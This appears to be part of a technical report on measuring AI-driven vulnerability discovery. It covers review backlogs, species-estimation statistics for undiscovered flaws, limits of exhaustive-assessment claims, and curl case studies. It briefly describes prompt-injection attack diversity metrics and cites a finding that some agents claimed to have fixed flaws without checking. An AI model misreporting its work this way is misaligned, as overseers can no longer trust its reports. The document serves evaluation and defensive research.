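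An AI judge, GPT-5.6 terra, decided whether each HoF-Bench report matched a known flaw, which required identifying the same code, cause, attack conditions and effect. The judge wasn't told which model had written each report, but no human audited its decisions. The best-scoring model came from the same GPT-5.6 family, and a judge may be biased towards reports written in a familiar style. Having people grade a random sample of the verdicts would show how often the judge is wrong.

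### Findings that nobody has checked

A search may also find a real flaw that nobody has time to confirm. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
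| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of projects with a reported flaw also rose to 680, from the 281 quoted in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

Outside firms had reviewed 8% of the candidates by May and 17% by November, but the number of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 to 31,590. Between those dates, the firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day while the total grew by about 91 a day. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to clear the existing backlog. The comparison is rough, partly because the November figures include Claude models besides Mythos Preview. In its May update, Anthropic described people's capacity to check, report and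 patch flaws as the bottleneck.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before checking. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

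Maintainers sometimes disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 published reports to curl from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Curl's developers rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. Since curl's code is unusually well tested, other projects might accept a larger share.

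Severity ratings need checking too. Mythos Preview rated eight of 27 published flaws as critical, but only one kept that rating. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Temporal that the maintainers rated low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. A model can't always learn such conditions from source code.

Because of the review backlog, the number of confirmed flaws depends partly on how many reviewers were available. A part of the code with no confirmed flaws may have dozens of reports waiting for review.

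### Measuring the variety of attack paths

Researchers cannot measure recall for exploit chains through a real system, because nobody has a complete list of them. They can still measure how varied the successful attacks are. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks that plant instructions in text an AI agent will read. It labels each successful attack with its consequence, its method and where the attacker's text entered, and counts the distinct combinations.

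Searches can rank differently by the number of combinations they find than by their success rate. In one comparison, a search that concentrated on promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 combinations, while one that concentrated on new attacks succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

He and colleagues also measure how evenly the successes are spread. If there are K categories and category k has a share pₖ of the successes, their two measures are

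normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ ÷ ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Normalised entropy runs from 0, when every success is in one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two successes drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories.

Suppose three searches of the dental site each find ten attack paths, with four possible consequences: reading records, changing bills, taking over accounts and shutting down the site.

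| Search | Paths for each consequence | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| B | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| C | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Entropy ranks B above C because B found all four consequences, but the Gini–Simpson index ranks C slightly higher because one consequence dominates B's results.

Neither measure can account for a category that nobody listed. The count of combinations can also exceed the number of underlying flaws, because one missing check may allow several different attacks. A search can score well on variety even if it finds very little, so the total number of confirmed paths should appear beside the score.

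### What to record for each run

Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell why a system in DARPA's final had missed a flaw, because teams uploaded only some of their logs and the entries weren't always in order. They recommend recording intermediate results, decisions and the state of the environment. The harness, rather than the agent, should write as much of this record as possible, since *CyberGym-E2E* found that some agents claimed to have fixed a flaw without checking.

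A useful record of one run on the dental site might look like this:

| What to log | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Code version, settings and two test patients, Ana and Ben |
| Set-up | Model, harness version, full prompt, tools and budget |
| Code read | All of the bill page, the first 200 lines of the login page |
| Code executed | 92% of the branches in the bill page, none behind the print link |
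| Oracles | Crash detector and a list of who may open which bill |
| Rules tested | "Patients may open only their own bills": broken on the bill page, not tested on the print link |
| Chains tried | Password reset, abandoned because the agent had no staff number |
| Findings | One missing check, reproduced by the harness, awaiting human review |
| Reason for stopping | Budget ran out after the test server had been down for ten minutes |

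The untested and abandoned entries, which a list of findings alone would leave out, are especially useful for planning the next run. An agent could test the print link as Ana and Ben, then return to the password reset if it finds a staff number on a bill.

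## Estimating how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered

Records of past runs can also help researchers estimate how many vulnerabilities those runs missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the species on an island, because some species are too rare to turn up in a survey. They estimate the number of missed species from the number seen only once or twice. If there are many of these, the survey probably missed others.

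In 2018, Marcel Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing in a framework called STADS ("software testing as species discovery"). Each input the fuzzer generates is a sample, like an animal caught in a trap, and each bug or new program behaviour is a species. For AI search, each run can be a sample and each vulnerability can be a species.

### The chance that the next run finds something new

Suppose 1,000 fresh runs with the same set-up each report exactly one real vulnerability. Many runs report the same ones, but 30 vulnerabilities are *singletons*, meaning that only one run found them. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next run finds something no earlier run has found. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from wartime code-breaking, is the number of singletons divided by the number of runs:

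missing mass ≈ f₁/n = 30/1,000 = 3%

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive this by leaving out one run at a time and checking whether any of the other 999 found the same vulnerability. If none did, the run left out would have found something new had it come last. This is true of exactly 30 runs, so a run that follows 999 others has about a 3% chance of finding something new. The next run follows 1,000 others, so its chance is very slightly lower.

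Chatterjee and colleagues also cite a limit on the estimate's error that holds for any mixture of common and rare flaws. The average squared error is at most 1/n for n runs, so with 1,000 runs the typical error is at most about 3.2 percentage points. That is as large as the estimate, though most mixtures would give a smaller error. With ten runs, the limit is 32 points, too large to be much use.

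Small samples are a problem because the estimate depends on a few rare events. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answered one question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning was 20%, close to the 21% they had assumed to be the true value. If only two meanings had appeared once, the estimate would have been 13%.

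Real runs often report several findings, and f₁/n then estimates how many new ones the next run will add. In the ten identical scans of Pillow described earlier, 55 of the 243 reported locations appeared in only one run. Averaged over every possible order of the runs, the tenth therefore added 5.5 new locations, and an eleventh should add slightly fewer. The second run had added 32, so later runs were finding fewer new locations but had not stopped finding them.

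### How many flaws a 3% chance represents

The missing mass doesn't show how many flaws remain. A 3% chance of a new finding could come from one flaw that is fairly easy to find or from hundreds that are very hard to find:

| Flaws remaining | Chance that a run finds each one | Expected finds in 100 more runs | Expected number still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 2.9 | 27.1 |
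| 300 | 0.01% | 3.0 | 297.0 |

Chatterjee and colleagues mention a simple way to turn the missing mass into a count. If the 1,000 runs found 200 distinct flaws and the missing mass is 3%, the total is about 200/0.97, or 206, which leaves six undiscovered. This assumes the missed flaws are about as easy to find as the known ones. They are probably harder, since 1,000 runs missed them, so six is likely too low.

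The missing mass also applies only to the set-up that produced the samples. When Team Atlanta's fuzzer stopped making progress, it probably had almost no chance of exploiting another test vulnerability soon, even though it had not exploited 46 of the 54.

### Estimating a total from two searches

In April 2015, the security researcher Dan Geer suggested two other methods from wildlife biology in *The Undiscovered*, a column for the computing association USENIX. Geer wanted to know whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one makes a significant difference if a program has six, but almost none if it has 6,000.

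The first method, *capture–recapture*, starts with catching some frogs in a pond, marking them and letting them go. The share of marked frogs in a second catch should match the share of the whole pond that was marked. If the first catch has n₁ frogs, the second has n₂, and m of the second are marked, then m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, which gives

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

In Geer's example, the first catch is 41 frogs and the second is 62, six of them already marked, so the estimate for the pond is about 424 frogs. Geer recommends a corrected formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 377. For software, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that two independent searches found, and m is the number that both found.

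The *removal method* requires two hunts with equal effort. The frogs caught in the first hunt stay out of the pond, so the second should catch fewer. If each hunt catches the same share p of the frogs present, the first catches pN and the second catches (1 − p) times as many. Solving for N gives

N ≈ n₁²/(n₁ − n₂)

Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, apply Geer's method to two security teams that find 80 and then 60 vulnerabilities. Each hunt found about a quarter of what was there, which implies 320 in total. After both hunts, 180 would remain. (Geer's own example uses catches of 78 and 57, which imply about 290.)

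Small changes in the number of vulnerabilities the second team found would greatly affect this estimate. If the team had found 70, the estimate would double to 640, and if it had found 50, the estimate would fall to 213. If it had found 80 or more, the formula would give no sensible answer.

Something like this happened with curl. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort wrote that AISLE's system found six vulnerabilities after developers had fixed the one that Mythos Preview found. Putting one and then six into the formula gives a total of −0.2. The hunts were probably not equal, since they used different systems. Another commenter also objected that AISLE had been scanning curl for months, while Mythos Preview had roughly one attempt.

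### An illustration with Echo's three models

The statistician Anne Chao developed the Chao2 estimator, which can combine results from more than two searches. Echo's comparison provides suitable counts. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 100 of the 121 potential issues came from exactly one model, 20 from two and one from all three.

To see how Chao2 works, suppose each of the three models has the same chance p of reporting each issue. The expected share of issues reported by no model is (1 − p)³, by one model 3p(1 − p)², and by two models 3p²(1 − p). Dividing the one-model share by the two-model share gives (1 − p)/p. Echo had 100 one-model issues and 20 two-model issues, a ratio of 5, so p is 1/6. There are then 5/3 times as many missed issues as one-model issues, or about 167, which brings the total to 288.

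For k searches, the general formula is

N ≈ S + ((k − 1)/k) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

where S is the number of distinct issues found, Q₁ is the number found by exactly one search, and Q₂ is the number found by exactly two. If some issues are harder to find than others, the true total is likely to be higher, because hard issues add many misses but few repeated finds. Statisticians therefore treat Chao2 as a lower bound.

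Errors in the counts can make the estimate much too high or too low. Echo tested only 55 findings, and its published totals are slightly inconsistent. The overlap counts imply 143 findings (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), but Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* gives 152 after cleanup. The other nine could be repeats within a single model's list. The next table shows how some hypothetical errors would change the estimate.

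| Hypothetical error in Echo's counts | Corrected counts for one, two and three models | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 20, 1 | 288 |
| Half the one-model issues and a quarter of the two-model issues are false | 50, 15, 1 | 122 |
| Ten flaws that two models found appear as 20 separate one-model issues | 80, 30, 1 | 182 |
| Ten of the two-model issues each combine two different flaws | 120, 10, 1 | 611 |

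False reports and missed duplicates therefore made the original estimate too high in these examples, and wrongly merged flaws made it too low. A false report that every search repeats can instead lower the estimate. If both of Geer's catches had included the same ten imaginary frogs, the estimate would have fallen from 424 to about 230, because the extra overlap would have made the pond look better covered.

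False reports from AI often don't repeat, though. About half of the extra reports that Tal and colleagues collected at Snyk appeared in only one scan, and any false ones among them add to the count of singletons.

Chao2 also assumes that the searches are about equally strong. If one model finds half of all flaws and two others each find a tenth, independently of one another, the formula gives about twice the true number of missed flaws. Mythos produced 25 of Echo's 42 successful tests, so unequal strength may have raised the estimate of 288.

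Another formula, Good–Toulmin, predicts how many new issues further searching would find. Vipulanandan and colleagues describe it as working well when there are no more additional samples than original ones, but as unstable beyond that. For three more runs like Echo's, it predicts 100 − 20 + 1 = 81 new issues. For 30 more runs, it predicts 10 × 100 − 10² × 20 + 10³ × 1 = 0, which can't be right if the first three of those runs would find 81.

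### When some flaws are much harder to find

The biggest problem for AI search is that some flaws are far easier to find than others. In the earlier example, each search has a 30% chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 1% chance of finding each of 300 hard ones. On average, a search finds nine flaws, and two searches have 1.83 flaws in common. Capture–recapture then gives an estimate of about 44 flaws (9 × 9/1.83), although the program has 320.

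Geer relays the remedy of grouping flaws of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately, from a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta about design reviews at Bell Labs. This works for the easy flaws, where each search finds six and the two share 1.8 on average, which gives an estimate of 20. For the hard flaws, each search finds three, but the two share only 0.03 on average. In about 97% of cases they would share none, and the formula would divide by zero. Vander Wiel and Votta warned that each group needs some faults that more than one reviewer has found.

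Flaws that a set-up can never find are an even bigger problem for these estimates, because they never appear in the counts. For any two of the runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 matched the same 25 of Snyk's 44 findings, capture–recapture estimates a total of 25 × 25/25 = 25. This implies that none remain, although both runs missed the other 19 findings.

### When the searches are not independent

Searches that share a model, a prompt or a starting point tend to find the same flaws, as may have happened in Samba and the Linux kernel. This extra overlap lowers the estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

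A harness can also make overlap less likely, which raises the estimate. For example, Anthropic's harness assigned each agent a different file. If two agents each find five flaws in their own files and none in common, the formula would give an infinite estimate, even if the agents had found every flaw in both files. To get a useful estimate, a team would have to run the whole search twice, with both searches free to examine every file.

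Coordination between agents creates a similar problem. PentesterLab describes a group of agents that shared tools, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look. Its findings overlapped surprisingly little with those of agents working independently on assigned parts of the code. Low overlap could mean that many flaws remain undiscovered, but here it could also mean that the two methods tend to find different kinds of flaws.

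### When the software changes between searches

Capture–recapture and the removal method assume that the set of flaws stays the same, apart from those the search removes. Most active software gains new flaws as developers add code, which pushes both estimates up. If the second team in the earlier example found 60 old flaws plus ten that developers had introduced since the first hunt, its total would be 70 and the removal estimate would rise from 320 to 640.

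Fixing flaws between two capture–recapture searches also raises the estimate. The second search can't find the fixed flaws, so the overlap shrinks. The simplest solution is to run both searches on the same saved version of the code.

A fix can also expose flaws that were previously unreachable, such as those that caused the recurring hang in PDFBox. A second search could then easily be more productive than the first.

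### Adaptive bias

Good–Turing requires independent samples whose order doesn't matter, and Chatterjee and colleagues warn that it may fail when samples depend on one another. Most modern fuzzers don't meet this requirement because they save any input that reaches new code and later make small changes to it, so each discovery alters which inputs come next. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz studied this problem in 2021 and called it *adaptive bias*.

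Suppose a fuzzer tries 100,000 inputs on an image program. Nearly all have an invalid header, so the program rejects them, and only ten behaviours appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is therefore 10/100,000, or 0.01%. The next input has a valid header, and the fuzzer starts making variations of it. If one variation in 50 now produces a new behaviour, the true chance is 2%, about 200 times the estimate. The estimate catches up slowly because it still includes the first 100,000 inputs.

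The estimate can also be too high. On a larger version of the dental site, an agent might find one missing permission check, look for the same mistake on similar pages and find eight more. If nobody else has found these flaws, all nine are singletons, which makes new findings look common even though the agent may have just checked the last of the similar pages.

Treating each fresh run as one sample avoids much of this problem. Steps within a run can depend on earlier ones, as long as no information passes between runs. AFuzz's shared record of past ideas would pass information between runs, as would a prompt that lists earlier findings. A team that needs both an efficient search and an estimate could reserve part of its budget for independent runs and base the estimate only on those.

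Steering also affects the removal method. PentesterLab reports that the coordinated agents kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. This could mean that the search had not noticeably reduced the number left, or that the agents got better at searching as the remaining flaws became harder to find, and the two effects cancelled out.

### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

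*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) uses Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next defect a user encounters is unknown. Its samples come from people using the software rather than from a fuzzer or an agent. The estimate is s/n, where n is the number of times test users ran into a defect and s is the number of defects reported exactly once.

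This method gives more weight to defects that affect many people. Ten defects behind an obscure settings menu may trouble fewer users than one on the login page. The method doesn't require an estimate of how many defects exist or a model of how people use the software, because the number of reports reflects how often people run into each defect.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call s/n an upper bound because it counts every singleton as a sign of something unseen, although some are known defects that appeared only once. The bound holds only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true chance in 47% of the samples. A developer with one sample therefore can't treat the estimate as a guaranteed upper bound.

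The method also needs reports that record each encounter with a defect separately, as automatic crash reports do. In an ordinary bug tracker with one entry per defect, every defect is a singleton, so the estimate is always 100%. The test users must resemble the eventual users, and each encounter must be independent of the others.

The estimate also depends on whether n counts reports or users. Suppose 100,000 people test a program, 1,000 of them each report a defect, and 30 defects appear in only one report. The chance that the next report describes a new defect is about 3%, but the chance that the next user encounters one is only about 0.03%, because 99% of users had no problem. Using 3% for users would be safe but far too pessimistic.

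Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the estimate also accounts for defects hidden behind other defects, since nobody can reach the hidden ones in the current version. That is true only until developers fix the outer defect. Suppose a crash on the dental site's login page stops a fifth of patients. It generates hundreds of reports, so it isn't a singleton. Once developers fix it, those patients might all run into a second crash on the next page, which the earlier estimate would not have reflected. Developers therefore need a new estimate after each important fix.

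For security, the main limitation is that attackers don't behave like ordinary users. Ana has no reason to change the number in her bill's web address, so thousands of patients could use the dental site without exposing the missing ownership check. The estimated risk to users could be close to zero even if an attacker could find the flaw within minutes.

### Whether vulnerabilities are running out

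If searches were using up the supply of vulnerabilities, the same effort should find fewer over time. Public figures mostly show total findings rising instead. According to Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, Linux kernel developers recorded about 500 vulnerabilities per release around version 6.9, roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. The magazine attributes the increase to AI and notes that it reflects more discoveries, not more flaws in the kernel.

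Geer suggested treating a program's patch history as a series of searches, each removing the flaws it finds, and reading a steady rate of patches as a sign that flaws are dense. But this works only if search effort stays roughly constant, and the effort spent on the kernel has clearly grown. The same counts could come from programs with very different total numbers of flaws. In the next table, three successive searches find 500, 1,200 and 2,000 flaws in each of two imaginary programs, and no new flaws are added.

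| Flaws at the start | Share found by each search | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5%, 13%, 24% | 6,300 |
| 100,000 | 0.5%, 1.2%, 2.0% | 96,300 |

The first program has lost more than a third of its flaws and the second less than 4%, but the published counts are identical. Kernel developers may also remove undiscovered flaws by deleting code. Linux Magazine reports that the networking team is considering this for old code, including drivers that probably have no real users, to avoid a stream of AI bug reports about it.

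Lbath and colleagues looked in public vulnerability records for signs that undiscovered flaws are running out. The monthly number of new records rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. From July to October, flaws that were at least ten years old and rated critical or high appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Such a large increase would be surprising if earlier searches had found nearly all the flaws in old code. They conclude that flaws in the code they could date show no sign of running out so far.

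That conclusion covers only some software, because the age of the flaw is known for most kernel records but for just 2% to 3% of the others. The increase also shows that newer tools can find flaws that earlier ones missed, but not how many more they can find.

The same data give a rough idea of how much the search effort has grown. From 2025 to 2026, the number of records that name a finder grew by a factor of 2.1 and the number of distinct finders by a factor of 2.6, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. This fall could be a sign of depletion, but effort varies too much from one finder to another for the comparison to settle the question. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, and many of them may have searched only briefly.

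Earlier research is mixed as well. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla asked whether finding and fixing flaws has a measurable benefit. Among the studies that Lbath and colleagues review, one found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software, while another found that discoveries in OpenBSD declined after years of audits. Both outcomes are possible because a small, carefully maintained system may run low on findable flaws, while a large one that keeps adding code does not.

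Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the bug-bounty company HackerOne, argue that vulnerabilities were probably dense all along. They imagine an AI search that finds 800 flaws and then 720, which implies a total of 8,000. Their real example is a two-week search of about 6,000 Firefox files, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports that led to 22 official vulnerability records. A single search gives no rate of decline. They also note that Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits from Firefox flaws where Opus 4.6 built two. Both models started from the same flaws, so this comparison measures skill at building exploits, not the number of flaws in Firefox.

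A better test would keep the search constant by running the same model, harness and budget several times on each new release of a program. The team would also need to run this set-up on an old release with the known flaws fixed, to separate the effect of fixes from the effect of new code. If the number of confirmed findings fell on the old release but not on the new ones, the fixes would be reducing the number of flaws that model could find while developers added others.

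## Whether search results can support a claim of exhaustive assessment

An *exhaustive claim* is a statement that no vulnerability of a stated kind remains within a stated scope. Estimates like Good–Turing and capture–recapture can't support one, because flaws that a search never finds don't appear in its counts. Search results can support several weaker claims, but a careless writer can easily go further and conclude that no flaws exist because the search found none.

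### Five claims and the evidence for each

The table orders the possible claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example on the dental site |
|---|---|---|
| These flaws exist | A test that reproduces each one, and confirmation from someone other than the finder | Ana can open Ben's bill |
| The search examined this scope in this way | The code version, the set-up, the exclusions and a record kept by the harness | Agents tested the ownership rule on the bill page but not the print link |
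| A search with measured recall found nothing more | A trial of the same set-up on similar flaws it had not seen before | The set-up found 16 of 20 planted permission flaws, then none on the real site |
| The discovery rate is below a stated limit | A fixed number of independent, comparable runs | After 100 clean runs, the limit for another run is about 3% |
| No flaw of this kind exists | A check of every case, or a proof | No patient can open another patient's bill by any route |

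Checking an AI system's claims can confirm individual flaws, but even a thousand confirmed flaws provide no evidence about how many others the search missed. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, Cisco wrote that a frontier model's unreviewed vulnerability claims are wrong often enough to be worthless. Cisco got better results by making systems produce claims they could check, and then check them, than by telling models to be careful.

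A clean result is much more informative when the search's recall has been measured. Suppose half of all sites like the dental site have a missing ownership check. If a search that catches 80% of such flaws finds none on the dental site, the chance that the site has one falls from 50% to about 17%. If the search catches only 40%, close to Claude Opus 5's recall in Semgrep's test, the chance falls only to about 38%.

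A low discovery rate isn't always better evidence of exhaustive assessment than a good recall score. A thousand runs in which a crash detector finds nothing would put a very low upper limit on the discovery rate, but they would provide almost no information about access-control flaws, such as one customer being able to open another's bill.

### When every run finds nothing

Suppose n independent runs with the same set-up all find nothing. If each run has probability q of finding something, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%. Any larger q would make a clean result even less likely. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

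q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A single clean scan rules out very little, and even 100 clean runs are less reassuring than they seem. If the true chance of finding a vulnerability is 3% per run, another 100 runs have about a 95% chance of finding one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), so an attacker who repeated the defender's whole search might well succeed.

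A program can have many flaws even when each run is unlikely to find a new one. One program might have a single flaw that each run finds with probability 2%, and another might have 200 flaws that each run finds with probability 0.01% each. For both programs, the chance that 100 runs find no flaws is about 13%.

The bound also applies only to searches with the same set-up. Even if a hundred runs with a crash detector find nothing, a patient might still find the ownership flaw on the first try by changing one digit in a web address.

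The runs also have to be comparable. If a harness assigns a thousand agents to a thousand different files, each file gets roughly one search, so for a flaw in any one file, n is closer to 1 than to 1,000. Runs in which no search took place don't count. In the AnonVul test with larger budgets, safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra. Counting those attempts as clean runs would give a bound of about 15% without any searching. A team should also choose n beforehand. If it keeps running searches until it gets ten clean runs in a row, it will eventually get them, even with a set-up that often finds something.

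### Checking every case

A claim of exhaustive assessment needs a method that covers every case within the claim's scope. The simplest method is to try every case. If the dental site has 400 patients, 3,000 bills and two known routes to a bill, there are 2.4 million combinations of patient, bill and route. At 100 requests a second, a tester could try them all in under seven hours.

If the site refuses every request for someone else's bill, the tester has shown that the ownership rule held for the patients, bills and routes tested, at that time. The result doesn't cover a third route that nobody listed, or untested combinations of options, such as the printable copy with a name search. Testing every case also becomes impractical as inputs get larger. A computer can test the roughly 4.3 billion cases for a function with two 16-bit inputs, but not the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ cases for one with two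 64-bit inputs.

*Bounded model checking* can cover many more cases without running each one. A tool translates the program and a rule into a logical formula whose solutions are the ways the program can break the rule within a set number of steps. If a solver shows that the formula has no solution, the program can't break the rule within that number of steps.

A check that covers only a limited number of loop repetitions can miss errors that occur in later ones. Suppose a loop copies appointments into an array with room for ten. A check of up to ten repetitions finds no problem, but the eleventh writes past the end of the array. Some tools can also check whether the loop could ever repeat more times than the limit. If it can't, the result covers every possible number of repetitions, provided that the tool models the language and machine correctly.

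### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover an unlimited number of cases. The best-known example in security is the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C follow a formal specification, and a computer checked the proof. The proof rules out buffer overflows and null-pointer errors in that code, among other errors.

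The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler. A program can also follow its specification and still leak data if the specification permits the leak. Researchers later proved that seL4 can keep one program's data from reaching another. That proof doesn't cover *timing channels*, where an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes, so a timing attack could expose data even though the proof is correct.

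Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, describes how these limits work in practice. Monad accepts transactions before running them, using account balances that are a few blocks old. By the time a transaction runs, its sender might have spent the money needed for the fee, which would halt the chain. The design therefore reserves part of each balance for fees. The company proved that the sender of any accepted transaction can pay the fee when it runs.

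The first proof concerned a mathematical model of this rule. When programmers then implemented the rule in C++, they introduced a bug that the model didn't have. Another feature, developed at the same time, had changed how the software should read balances when it runs transactions in parallel. The bug crashed one computer on a test network, and the team fixed it before launch. The company later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

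Even that proof depends on seven assumptions about the rest of the transaction system, mainly about how transactions can change balances. The Rust code that decides which transactions to accept has no proof yet. The rule about fees also omits some desirable behaviour. An internal review found that the system cancelled some transactions unnecessarily, which didn't break the rule.

Proofs can go out of date too. Category Labs proved that an earlier version of its parallel execution code gives the same result as running transactions one at a time. The proof uses a simplified version of that code and doesn't account for changes since February 2025.

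Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the C++ bug when it had only the code and the design document. It found the bug after the researchers gave it a formal specification of the function and explicitly asked for a counterexample. As in Anthropic's experiment with supplied invariants, a precise rule made the search much easier. Category Labs now writes the specification first, asks models for counterexamples, and attempts a proof only after fixing what they find. It says it ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions, but a specification looks worth writing even if nobody finishes the proof.

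### Later finds in NGINX and FFmpeg

A flaw found later disproves a claim of exhaustive assessment only if it was already in the version searched and fell within the claim's scope. Even showing that the search missed the flaw requires a record of that search.

On 13 May 2026, the security company depthfirst disclosed an 18-year-old flaw in the web server NGINX. depthfirst's *NGINX Rift* lists the affected open-source versions as 0.6.27 to 1.30.0, and a notice from Openwall (2026) gives the same range. According to the notice, the flaw allows code execution only on systems that don't randomise memory locations. depthfirst's summary omits this condition.

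Anyone who searched a recent version of NGINX before that date was searching code that contained the flaw. This is good evidence that popular software can still contain a serious problem after years of scrutiny. But neither account mentions an earlier search with Mythos Preview, so the flaw isn't evidence that Mythos missed it.

FFmpeg is a better candidate for a missed bug, because Anthropic did search it with Mythos Preview. Calling any of the bugs depthfirst found in FFmpeg a miss would still require evidence that the faulty code was in the version Anthropic searched and that an agent had examined it.

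### Later finds in curl

The evidence for curl is much better. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the scan that produced the single low-severity vulnerability mentioned earlier. He received the report from someone else who had access to the model. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug, and rejected three as documented behaviour.

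Stenberg also published the full log, *curl security review log* (bagder, 2026). The scan began on 6 May 2026 and covered one version of the code, about 178,000 lines long. In the first phase, agents read about 64,000 of those lines (36%) one by one and searched the rest of the library for risky patterns. Later phases looked for variants of curl's 188 known vulnerabilities and ran some experiments. The log marks many areas "clean", so outsiders can compare these verdicts with later discoveries.

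Four later flaws are especially useful for this comparison. curl's *SASL double-free* (2026) describes a login flaw that AISLE reported on 14 May, eight days after the scan began. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* gives the history of a flaw in HTTP/2, a web protocol, and curl (2026) gives the history of a flaw in WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open. The fourth flaw, recorded in OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932*, let an application reuse a connection after the private-key settings had changed.

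| Later flaw | In curl since | Entry in the May log | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing the same memory twice during login | 8.15.0 (2025) | Login code clean | 8.21.0 (June) |
| Using freed memory in HTTP/2 server push | 7.44.0 (2015) | HTTP/2 code clean, apart from a minor leak | 8.22.0 (September) |
| Reading past a buffer in WebSocket uploads | 7.86.0 (2022) | WebSocket code clean | 8.23.0 (October) |
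| Reusing a connection after private-key settings changed | 7.7 (2001) | Settings covered, apart from one callback | 8.21.0 (June) |

The dates and version ranges show that all four flaws were in the code that Mythos scanned. The first three are memory errors in areas marked clean in the log. The log's statement that the scan found "zero memory-safety vulnerabilities" is still true, but concluding from it that none existed would have been wrong.

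The scan seems to have missed some of these flaws for reasons other than failing to open the right file. The HTTP/2 entry mentions a limit on server-push headers, so the scan had looked at some of the relevant code. It may have missed the connection flaw by misjudging settings it had compared, although the one-line entry is too brief to be sure. The login flaw affects only copies of curl built with an optional library. Under the scan's rules, a finding counted only if a normal build included the code, so the scan may have discarded or ignored flaws of this kind.

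Later finds also put an upper limit on the scan's recall. The curl project soon listed 18 vulnerabilities in version 8.20.0, released a week before the scan. If all 18 were still in the code and one was the flaw that Mythos found, the scan's recall was at most 1 in 18, or about 6%. Further discoveries can only lower that figure. However, the figure describes a single scan, and other people then put much more effort into searching curl for flaws. AISLE credits Stenberg's post with setting off a wave of research. AISLE found six of the 18, which SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports were all of medium or low severity.

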